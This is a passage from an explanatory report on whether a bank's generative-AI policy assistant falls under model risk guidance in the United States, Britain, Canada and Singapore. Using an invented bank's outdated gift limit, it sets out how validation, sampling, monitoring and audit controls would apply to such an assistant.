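A policy assistant that writes its answers with a language model is generative AI, so the third footnote excludes it. Applying the definition still shows whether the assistant would be covered if the agencies removed the footnote.

The assistant is complex. It is also a quantitative method, although staff see only words, because its search compares vectors and its language model calculates how likely each possible next word is. The definition includes systems and approaches as well as methods, so combining several programs doesn't exclude the assistant.

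The next condition, that the method applies statistical, economic or financial theories, probably holds too, because a language model learns statistical patterns in which words tend to follow which from a large amount of text. People chose much of the design by trial and error, with little theory to guide them, which might count against this condition, but the same is true of many AI models that the agencies cover.

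The assistant also processes input data, namely the question and the retrieved passages. Nothing in the definition requires the input to be numerical.

A policy assistant fails the last condition, that the output be a quantitative estimate. The £50 in "Gifts up to £50 need no approval" is not an estimate, because the policy owner chose it and anyone can look it up. A default rate of 1% is an estimate because nobody yet knows how many borrowers will default. Even if every answer is the system's best guess at what the policy requires, a guess in words is not a quantitative estimate. Without the footnote, the assistant as a whole would probably fall outside the guidance.

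The assistant's parts are harder to classify. The search uses a statistical method to give each passage a numerical similarity score, and the model that produces the vectors need not generate text. Read literally, the guidance could cover the search as a non-generative AI model but exclude the language model that receives its results. The same question arises for an assistant that only finds and displays passages.

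Most banks would probably reject that reading, since no one makes a business decision from a similarity score and governing only half of a system would be odd. But at the invented bank the error began in the search, which ranked the regional page above the current policy, so applying the guidance to the search alone would test the part that failed.

The definition could also cover features that builders add later, such as a "92% likely to be correct" label below an answer. Unlike the answer, the label is a quantitative estimate. The footnote would presumably exclude the label too if the language model wrote it, but if a separate statistical program calculated it, that program might count as a model.

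### Britain: words can be an output

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, defines a model almost as SR 11-7 does, but its definition ends differently. Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, a model quantitatively applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into output. Both the input and the output can be quantitative or qualitative.

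That ending removes the main obstacle in the American definition. If the output can be qualitative, "quantitative" must describe the method, and a policy assistant's method is quantitative. The definition also adds mathematical theories and techniques, which answers the engineer's objection because comparing vectors is a mathematical technique.

The remaining doubt is whether the assistant is used for the kind of decision the principles cover. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), the supervisory statement that contains these principles, applies them to all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology" and whether the bank built or bought them. It explains business decisions broadly, starting with those about general business and day-to-day banking. A decision to send a client a hamper when a deal closes seems to fit. However, the explanation ends with "any other decisions relevant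 to the safety and soundness of firms", which suggests that the earlier kinds of decision should also be relevant to safety and soundness, and this would exclude a decision about one hamper.

A policy assistant probably meets bank supervisors' definition of a model, because it informs thousands of decisions, some of which concern bribery law. The case is weaker for an assistant that only helps staff find forms.

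The PRA expects firms to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity, so a policy assistant that counts as a model need not be treated like a capital model. For materiality, the PRA's examples of size are exposure, book or market value, and the number of customers a model applies to, none of which would reflect 10,000 staff asking about the gifts policy. Complexity includes how often people use the model, how easy its workings are to understand, and whether it relies on unstructured data such as ordinary text. A policy assistant could therefore score low on materiality and high on complexity, and the bank would have to decide which matters more.

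SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 and applies only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA limited it to those firms after consulting on a draft (*PS6/23*, 2023). Large banks such as Lloyds and Barclays have this permission, but many small banks don't, so SS1/23 doesn't cover them even if they use the same kind of assistant.

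An amendment of 23 April 2026 gives firms 12 months to comply when they receive this permission for the first time. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing policy. The amendment came six days after the American agencies excluded generative AI, and it did not change the British definition of a model.

The PRA has not treated the question as settled. In slides for a roundtable in October 2025, the Bank of England (2025) asked firms whether their frameworks under SS1/23 were sufficient for the risks of AI. At other AI roundtables, most participants did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules, according to a 2026 letter from the Bank and the PRA reposted by regalert.today. Firms that would have to follow new rules have an interest in saying this, but they may still be right.

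### Canada: a broad definition with an exit

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) goes further than the PRA. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, a model is an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, AI methods included, that "processes input data to generate results". It has three components, and a policy assistant has all of them:

- The data input is the question and the corpus.
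- The processing component identifies relationships between inputs, which is almost a description of how the search compares a question with a passage.
- The result has to be useful to business lines and control functions, and an answer about gifts is meant to be.

The earlier Canadian guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to the law firm DWW. OSFI dropped that limit in the version it released in September 2025. Some respondents asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI replied in the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23* that it had left the definition broad on purpose.

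OSFI's definition of model risk is also broader in practice than the American one. OSFI calls it a risk of "adverse financial impact", but its examples include operational and reputational consequences. A bribery investigation would count as one of these consequences, even if the bank never paid a fine.

Such a broad definition could create too much paperwork, so OSFI lets banks exempt models whose inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, is negligible. A bank needs a robust process for approving and tracking these exemptions. The practical question in Canada is therefore how much inherent risk the policy assistant carries.

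OSFI's factors for rating a model's risk include its business use, complexity, data reliability and regulatory risk. An assistant that helps staff find the leave form could reasonably get the exemption. One that answers questions about gifts to public officials would be harder to exempt, particularly if its corpus contained uncontrolled copies of old policies.

The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including branches of foreign banks. It will cover CIBC, which kept its own assistant away from tasks that depend on strict word-for-word instructions. That restriction is sensible, but it would not by itself take the assistant outside the guideline.

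### Singapore: rules for AI instead of models

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, avoided the question of what counts as a model by writing guidelines about AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS issued them on 7 October 2026 and that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Under the guidelines, firms should manage AI risks, including those from other companies' AI, throughout a system's life and in proportion to the risk.

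A policy assistant is therefore covered whether its output is a number or a sentence. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation of digital technology, lists generative AI and AI agents as within scope. It gives a starting date of 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over the life cycle of each AI system. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether more guidance on agentic AI would help.

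Regulating AI directly also raises problems of definition. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, objected that the draft guidelines used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. At the invented bank, each term would lead to a different test. A test of the language model alone would find nothing wrong, because the model accurately summarised the page it received. A test of the system would include the corpus, where the fault was. Only a test of the use case, answering questions about gifts, would show that the assistant needs to ask who the client is.

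### The four positions compared

| | Firms covered | Takes effect | What counts | Is a policy assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | 17 April 2026 | Complex quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates, excluding generative and agentic AI | No. The footnote excludes it, and its answers are probably not quantitative estimates anyway. |
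| United Kingdom | Firms with permission to use internal models for capital | 17 May 2024 | Quantitative methods with quantitative or qualitative output | Probably. The doubt is whether the questions staff ask it amount to business decisions. |
| Canada | All federally regulated financial institutions | 1 May 2027 | Assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that turn input data into results | Yes, but a bank can exempt it from most requirements if its risk is negligible. |
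| Singapore | All financial institutions | 7 October 2027, with life-cycle controls from 7 October 2028 | All AI technologies | Yes, in proportion to its risk. |

Suppose the bank is based in London, has permission to use internal models, and adds branches in New York and Toronto to its office in Singapore. The same assistant gives all four offices the old £100 limit. By the end of 2028, supervisors in London, Singapore and Toronto would expect the bank to have considered that risk under their model or AI guidance. In New York, the bank would have to rely on its general duty to manage its risks.

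The bank would save little by treating its New York staff differently, because all its staff use the same corpus and language model. It would probably be cheaper to govern the assistant once, to the strictest of the four standards. American banks with large operations abroad may reach the same conclusion, so the exclusion probably matters most to banks that operate only in the United States.

### The case for the American exclusion

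The agencies' only stated reason for the exclusion is that the technology is new and changing fast. The previous guidance lasted 15 years, and detailed instructions for testing the language models of April 2026 would already look dated. A bank might also have to keep following them after finding better tests.

That is a good argument against detailed instructions, but the 2026 guidance is mostly principles, which can last. The PRA published SS1/23 in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, and has not needed to exclude each new kind of model since. But the PRA was still asking firms in 2025 whether their frameworks were adequate for AI, so the British experience is inconclusive.

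A better argument is that the usual tests fit a policy assistant badly. One standard test, outcomes analysis, compares a model's output with what later happened. If the £10 billion of mortgages consists of 50,000 loans and the model predicts that 1% will default, the bank should see about 500 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(50,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 22, so 1,000 defaults would show that the model was wrong. Defaults cluster in recessions, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the bank can still count them without asking anyone to judge the model.

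If the assistant answers 50,000 questions, the bank does not automatically learn how many answers were wrong, because wrong answers about gifts rarely come to light by themselves. Someone has to check a sample of answers, and someone with authority has to settle questions such as the charity donation. The statistical experts who usually validate a bank's models are not especially qualified to do either.

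Some ordinary requirements would also be awkward to apply to a policy assistant. The PRA expects a bank to document the users of every model and makes those users accountable for taking the model's known limitations into account. That is reasonable when a dozen analysts use a pricing model, but with 10,000 staff it could easily turn into a notice that everyone accepts without reading.

Too broad a definition would also cause problems. If every tool that drafts an email had to go through the same process as a capital model, reviewers would have less time for the capital model, and impatient staff might use public chatbots instead. The agencies could have eased these problems by exempting tools that pose negligible risk, as OSFI did, but a bank would still have to assess each tool before exempting it.

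### The case against it

The objection to the exclusion is that it removed a framework before a replacement existed. The footnote tells banks to choose appropriate controls for generative AI but doesn't indicate what would be appropriate. In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects views without setting expectations, so it can only be a step towards a replacement.

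The exclusion also drops the warning about misuse, the attention to shared data and the need for effective challenge, which all fit a policy assistant very well, even though back-testing does not. Novelty is a weak reason for dropping them, because the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that inherent risk rises with complexity, and few of a bank's systems are more complex than a language model.

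The definition can also produce odd results. Suppose the invented bank wants to check expense claims for gifts and considers three tools. The American guidance excludes a program that rejects any claim over £50, because a fixed rule is too simple to count as a model. It covers a statistical model that estimates how likely each claim is to break the rules. It excludes an AI agent that reads the claim, looks up the policy and approves the payment, although the agent has the most scope for error and is the hardest of the three to test.

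The same thing can happen in lending, a bank's central business. The guidance covers a traditional model that estimates a borrower's chance of default. If a bank asks a language model for the same percentage, the footnote appears to exclude it, even though the output is still a quantitative estimate and the loan is the same size. A bank that disliked validation would have a small reason to choose the generative tool, but it would still be responsible for unsafe practices, which limits how far it could exploit the exclusion.

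The objection is weaker for policy assistants. SR 11-7 also defined a model by its quantitative estimates, so it never clearly covered a system that answers in sentences. Removing the footnote would not achieve much by itself, since the definition would probably still exclude the assistant, and banks face no criticism for departing from the guidance anyway. The exclusion matters more for generative AI that estimates credit losses or detects fraud, where the old framework clearly applied and the sums are larger.

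An American bank may no longer have a ready answer to who should check a policy assistant. If the assistant is a model, it goes on a list, and a team that did not build it has to examine it. If it isn't, the technology department may assume that compliance has checked the answers, while compliance assumes that the technology department has tested the system. At the invented bank, both departments could have done their jobs properly and still left the regional page in the corpus.

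## How model risk controls apply to a policy assistant

A bank can decide who checks the assistant by applying the controls it already uses for credit models, whether or not its supervisor would call the assistant a model. Most of those controls carry over, but the method of scoring accuracy does not. The bank can score a credit model against its records of which borrowers defaulted, whereas someone has to judge whether the assistant's answer about a gift hamper was right.

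### What American examiners may ask

The April 2026 guidance left American banks to choose their own controls for generative AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, partly fills that gap with a framework for examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The title is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. The OCC follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for everything that American law had called artificial intelligence, as well as for the technology's promise. The term therefore covers a policy assistant that looks up gift limits.

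The framework is a resource for examiners and places no requirements on banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). In practice, banks may still treat it much like a requirement. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, reported for Reuters that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, and a bank that knows what its examiner may ask has a reason to prepare. But a bank can use and defend another method without breaking a rule.

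The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars. The right-hand column applies them to the invented bank.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The invented bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may explain written policy but not rule on unclear cases |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | A councillor receives a gift that nobody approved |
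| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The assistant searches only current, approved policies |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Compliance reads the log and a named executive is responsible |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | The policy owner can replace a wrong answer within the hour |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | The bank keeps dated test results and audits them |

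Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Under this approach, a policy assistant's wrong answer about gifts is a compliance risk like any other breach of the gifts policy, which helps to establish who is responsible for it.

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own AI framework for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed financial firms, according to its news release, carried by Targeted News Service. State supervisors acted before there was a comprehensive federal rule on AI in finance, as PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that their examiners may use. The 79%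 is a share of banks, not of the money they hold, but it includes many banks that are too small for the April guidance to matter much.

Schroeder reported that American regulators have also been asking banks which advanced models they use, what limits they set and how they monitor them. A bank with a policy assistant should be able to answer all three questions.

### Inventory entry and permitted use

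Before launch, a bank may write down what the system is for, what it is not for, who or what may call on it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these points from the OCC framework. The invented bank's entry could read:

- Purpose: to tell staff what current internal policy requires, with a link to the text.
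- Outside its purpose: deciding cases that the text leaves open, approving gifts, giving legal advice.
- Users: employees only. No other system may use its answers without a new approval.
- Sources: the policy library, and nothing on regional pages or shared drives.
- Referral: questions about gifts to public officials go to the policy owner.
- Fallback: a link to the policy and the compliance team's address.

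A credit model's inventory entry lists its data fields and the loans it covers. For a policy assistant, the list of documents matters most, but the list of users matters too. If the entry had listed users, whoever connected the expense agent to the assistant would have had to ask first, and someone might have noticed that the bank was about to approve payments based on the assistant's answers.

A model inventory is useful only if it is accurate. The Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Britain's PRA held two roundtables with chief risk officers from 21 firms in October 2025. The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (Bank of England, 2025), describe firms whose inventories contradicted their own rules. For example, a firm's policy might rate every AI model as at least medium in complexity while its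 inventory lists AI models as low. The slides give the supervisor's view rather than the firms', and they do not mention generative AI. But a policy assistant could easily end up with the same mismatch, because whoever fills in the inventory form may think of the assistant as a search box.

### Whether a policy assistant belongs in a low tier

The risk tier determines how much testing and oversight a system gets. The OCC suggests that the tier may depend less on technical sophistication than on potential consequences, human oversight and "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much of the deciding or acting the bank hands to the system. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

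A policy assistant seems to belong near the drafting tool, and the case for a low tier is easy to state:

1. The assistant only gives information.
2. It takes no action, so it cannot send a gift or pay for one.
3. A person decides what to do with the answer.
4. A system like that can do little harm, because a person stands between its mistakes and their consequences.

An assistant that restates the £50 limit can fairly be described as one that "only gives information", but that description is less accurate when it says that a charity donation isn't a gift, because the manager will probably treat the answer as permission. A bank can keep the description accurate by making the assistant refer such questions to the policy owner, but the assistant's low risk tier then depends on the referral control, which someone has to test.

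Whether the assistant takes action depends on what the bank connects to it. At launch, nothing happens until a person acts on its answer. Once the expense agent uses the answer to approve the £75 claim, the two systems together look much more like the OCC's agent that starts transactions, even though the assistant has not changed. The factors in Morrison Foerster's summary include interdependencies and reversibility, so a new connection is a good reason to rate the system again.

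Most of the argument rests on the premise that a person decides. The premise is literally true, but the experiments on deference badly weaken it. If staff follow 80% of wrong answers, close to the rate in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the person removes only a fifth of the risk. The comparison with drafting also fails, because someone who asks for a draft email knows what they want to say and can see when the draft differs from it, while the manager is asking about the gift limit because they don't know it.

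The OCC framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. Human-in-the-loop generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while human-on-the-loop generally means that a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The framework itself is a small example of the first kind, since the OCC prepared it with AI help and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

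The manager reading an answer about hampers is not clearly in the loop or on the loop, because they can reject the answer but know too little to review it. A policy owner would be in the loop if they approved each answer before the manager saw it, and on the loop if they watched the log and could block an answer within the hour. Reading the log each Friday would not put them on the loop, because the hampers would already have gone out.

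Having a policy owner review every answer would be impractical. Suppose staff at the invented bank ask 60,000 questions a year. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the answers would take 15,000 hours. But only 60 of the questions mention a public official, and reviewing those answers would take 15 hours. Even if the assistant asked who the client was and found five times as many questions involving public officials, the reviews would take only 75 hours a year.

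The best reply in favour of a low tier is that strict controls can make things worse by driving staff elsewhere. A manager who has to wait two days may rely on memory, or ask a public chatbot that has never seen the bank's policy. Suppose strict controls cut the invented assistant's error rate from 2% to 1%, but staff take a share *s* of their questions to sources that are wrong 10% of the time. The overall error rate is then

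$$(1-s)\times1\%+s\times10\%$$

The overall rate reaches the original 2% when staff take about 11% of their questions elsewhere. If they take 30% elsewhere, it is 3.7%, nearly twice what it was before the bank tightened its controls.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. That seems right for questions about leave. But the argument that controls drive staff away applies only to controls they notice, such as delays and refusals. Staff don't notice an inventory entry, a test before launch or a monthly sample of answers, so these give them no reason to open a public chatbot. These controls do cost money and take reviewers' time, which is a reason to apply them more lightly to questions about leave.

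The bank should assign risk tiers by use. Questions about leave can go in a low tier, questions about client gifts in a middle tier, and questions about public officials in a high tier, along with any answer that another system acts on. If the bank's software allows only one tier per system, the bank should give the assistant the highest tier and vary the testing by use.

The Bank of England warned that using identical AI techniques across several countries or portfolios can raise aggregate materiality or complexity, even if each model looks minor by itself. The invented bank could have given the assistant a low rating in London, Singapore, New York and Toronto, even though it relied on the same outdated page in all four cities.

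### What counts as a correct answer

A bank validating a credit model also has to start by defining default, perhaps as a payment 90 days late. Anyone with the payment records can then check the model's predictions and will get the same result.

For a policy assistant, the bank needs an answer key approved by the policy owner. Some entries are simple, since anyone can read the £50 limit in the policy, but even these should list what a complete answer contains. If the question is about a £40 hamper for "a client", the correct first response is to ask who the client is, and replying "yes, that's under £50" is a fail.

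The assistant should refer the charity donation question until the policy owner rules on it. The bank should count how often the assistant refers questions, because an assistant that referred every question would be useless even though it never gave a wrong answer.

The policy owner's staff may disagree about what the policy means. Suppose two compliance officers at the invented bank separately answer the same 100 questions and differ on eight. The assistant's marks on those eight would depend mostly on which officer's answers were treated as correct. The policy owner has to rule on each one, and probably rewrite a paragraph or two of the policy. Validators of credit models can rarely clarify the outcomes they test against in this way.

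Before launch there is no log of staff questions, so the bank may test the assistant on old emails to compliance. These lean towards hard cases, because few people emailed to ask something they could easily look up. They may also be neater than what staff would type into the assistant. The Bank of England has similarly complained that firms often test AI models on clean data and then use them in messy conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic. Some test questions should therefore be written the way staff might type them, such as "client hamper 75 ok?"

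The bank should also hide some test questions from the builders, who would otherwise adjust the assistant until it passed. Setting aside a random sample from one pilot isn't enough. If all the pilot's questions came from London in March, the hidden ones would include none from Singapore or the Christmas period.

### How many questions to test

Suppose the bank wants to show that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* randomly drawn questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the bank needs

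$$(1-0.01)^n\le0.05$$

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 299. An assistant with an error rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of answering 299 questions without an error. So about 300 consecutive answers without an error support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

The bank has to set the number of questions and the number of errors it will allow before it starts testing. It needs 473 questions to allow one error and 628 to allow two. If it instead drew a new set of 299 questions after each failure, it would eventually pass almost any assistant. If the markers miss a fifth of the errors, the bank needs 373 questions with no error found, rather than 299, because each wrong answer has only an 80% chance of being caught.

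An assistant that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires answering all 299 questions without an error. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the error rate is above 1%, and a bank that has the resources for the larger samples should use them.

A bigger problem is what a random sample leaves out. The table divides up the invented bank's 60,000 yearly questions.

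| Subject of the question | Questions a year | Expected in a random 299 | Questions in a sample by subject | Error rate ruled out if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, pay and forms | 45,000 | 224 | 59 | 5% |
| Expenses and travel | 12,000 | 60 | 149 | 2% |
| Gifts to other clients | 2,940 | 15 | 299 | 1% |
| Gifts to public officials | 60 | 0.3 | 299 | 1% |

A random sample of 299 questions has a 74% chance of including none about public officials, so the assistant could get every question about them wrong and still pass. The bank's claim would also be true, since 60 wrong answers in 60,000 is an error rate of 0.1%.

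The number of wrong answers is a poor guide to the harm they cause. Suppose staff ask the assistant 45,000 questions about leave, pay and forms, and it gets 2% wrong. They also ask 60 questions about public officials, and it gets half wrong. If staff act on all the wrong answers, the 900 about leave, pay and forms cost £18,000 at an average of £20 each, while the 30 about public officials cost £600,000 at an average of £20,000 each.

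Sampling by subject lets the bank test more questions on subjects where a mistake would do more harm. With the 806 questions in the table, each subject has its own limit. The table includes fewer questions about leave than the random sample did, which is acceptable because the bank can tolerate more errors on that subject.

Staff ask only 60 questions of the kind in the last row each year, so the bank can't draw a sample of 299 real ones. It can mark the assistant's answers to all 60 after a year, but before launch it has to write its own questions. For example, it could combine five kinds of gift, five kinds of official, three prices and four offices to make 300. At the invented bank, the correct answer to all 300 is that the gift needs approval, so an assistant that gave that answer to every question would score full marks. The bank should therefore add questions about £40 gifts to private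 clients, which don't need approval.

Nor can the bank treat those 300 as a random sample. They cover the rule thoroughly, which is worth a lot, but the 1% limit applies strictly only to questions drawn at random from whatever the bank wants to know about. The combinations also tend to pass or fail together, and so do rewordings of one question. If the bank asks 30 questions in ten wordings each, it has 300 answers but much less evidence than 300 separate questions would give. A standard approximation is

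$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of wordings per question and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two wordings of the same question. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no errors would then support a claim that the error rate is below roughly 5%, not 1%.

A plain sample of questions measures how often the assistant is wrong. Rewording the questions is still worth doing because it tests whether a correct answer depends on how the manager happened to ask. The bank should avoid counting each wording as a separate question.

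Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal errors that occur only in some runs. If the assistant gets a question wrong in one run out of ten, testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. That would be too many for every question about leave, but it is practical for a few dozen questions about public officials, because a program can ask them overnight.

The bank should keep test results for each question, because different faults can produce the same overall score. Suppose it runs 100 questions ten times each and 950 of the 1,000 answers are right. The assistant may have answered 95 questions correctly every time and five wrongly every time, which suggests a few bad documents. Or it may have answered 50 questions correctly every time and each of the other 50 wrongly once, which suggests an unstable search or model.

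### Monitoring after launch

A policy assistant is in one respect easier to monitor than a credit model. The bank can check an answer about the gift policy the same afternoon, whereas it has to wait a year to see whether borrowers default.

Banks may not be checking that quickly. The Bank of England found that firms tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but mostly set no numerical limits in their policies. It thought six months between checks may be too long for AI models that adjust themselves. A policy assistant may not adjust itself, but its documents keep changing. With checks every six months, an error that starts on a random day goes unchecked for about three months on average. At the invented bank, the old limit lasted from 1 September to 1 December.

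The supervisor also suggested clear numerical triggers for revalidating a model. Suppose the invented bank checks 200 randomly chosen answers a month and revalidates the assistant if six or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 1%, chance alone will set off the trigger in about 1.6% of months. If the rate has risen to 4%, the trigger will go off in about 81% of months. A limit of three would catch problems sooner, but it would also go off in nearly a third of months when the error rate was still 1%, often enough that people would stop taking it seriously.

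This trigger would hardly ever catch a failure on questions about public officials, since 200 random questions will usually include none. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework suggests that monitoring cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. At the invented bank, the policy owner could read every logged answer about public officials and switch off answers on that subject after a single wrong one.

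The Bank of England advised firms to consider approving fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases, having a "kill switch". A policy assistant is easier to switch off than a credit model, because staff can still read the policies themselves, while a bank without its credit model needs another way to estimate who will default.

### When the vendor or the policy changes

A vendor may update the language model it sells to a bank, and the search model, instructions and documents can change too. American agencies expect banks to validate vendors' models, generally before first use, monitor them and record any customisation, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Those expectations come from the April guidance, which excludes generative AI, but the OCC treats some model risk principles as useful for it in the November framework.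 The bank may adapt how often and how independently it tests products that a vendor keeps updating.

The vendor's tests can't replace the bank's, because the vendor has never seen the gifts policy. Where the contract allows, the bank should keep the old version running until the new one has passed. It should then compare the two versions' answers to each question. If both versions get 970 of 1,000 questions right, the new version may still have fixed 20 old mistakes and made 20 others. If those 20 concern public officials, the bank should refuse the update despite the identical score.

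Small changes, such as an extra sentence in the instructions or 50 new documents, can add up even though each may not seem worth a retest. The Bank of England recommended tracking such changes together so that a model does not change substantially without review. The invented bank could retest after every tenth minor change or every month, whichever came first.

A policy change can change the right answer to a question, which has no close equivalent in credit modelling, where a borrower who defaulted in August has still defaulted in September. On 1 September the right answer about a £75 hamper changed from "no approval needed" to "approval needed", so every entry in the answer key needs a date from which it applies. If the policy owner revises the policy but forgets the key, the test will mark the new £50 limit as wrong and the old £100 limit as right. The invented bank would then see a perfect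 score from an assistant that was reading the forgotten regional page.

The simplest safeguard is to test the assistant as part of each policy revision. The policy owner writes a few questions whose answers the revision changes, along with the correct answers, and the new policy takes effect only after the assistant has answered them correctly.

### Independent challenge and internal audit

In a credit team, one person may know enough to provide effective challenge, but for the gifts policy the bank will probably need to pair a validator with a compliance officer who does not work for the policy owner, and give the pair authority to stop a launch.

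The pair can't overrule the policy owner on what the policy means, but they can point out that an entry in the answer key contradicts the published text, that the owner ruled differently on a similar case in June, or that half the staff misread a paragraph. Without this check, the same person would write the rule, write the answer key and judge the assistant.

The cause of a policy assistant's answer may be easier to trace than that of a credit model's prediction. Banks often use statistical techniques to estimate how much each input, such as income or debt, contributed to a prediction. The Bank of England warned that these techniques can rank inputs misleadingly because they assume the inputs are unrelated, which they rarely are. With a policy assistant, the challengers can see which passages the search returned. If they suspect the regional page, they can remove it from a test copy of the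 corpus and ask about the hamper several more times. If the answers change from £100 to £50, the page very probably caused the £100 answers.

The validator may also ask whether the bank needs generated answers for every subject. The Bank of England noted that simpler techniques may be more reliable where AI improves performance only a little. In the invented example, gifts to public officials always need approval, so one fixed sentence would be enough for that subject.

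Internal audit comes last and checks that the other controls were carried out. An auditor can often rerun a credit model on the same data and get the same number. A policy assistant may word its answer differently each time, so the auditor needs a stored record of the question, the answer, the passages retrieved and the versions of the model and instructions. One good test would be to trace each of ten recent policy revisions from the owner's signature to the answer key, the corpus and the assistant's current answers to staff.

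The auditors will also need to know the gift limit themselves. If they ask the assistant while it is still using the regional page, they will find nothing wrong with the £75 hamper.
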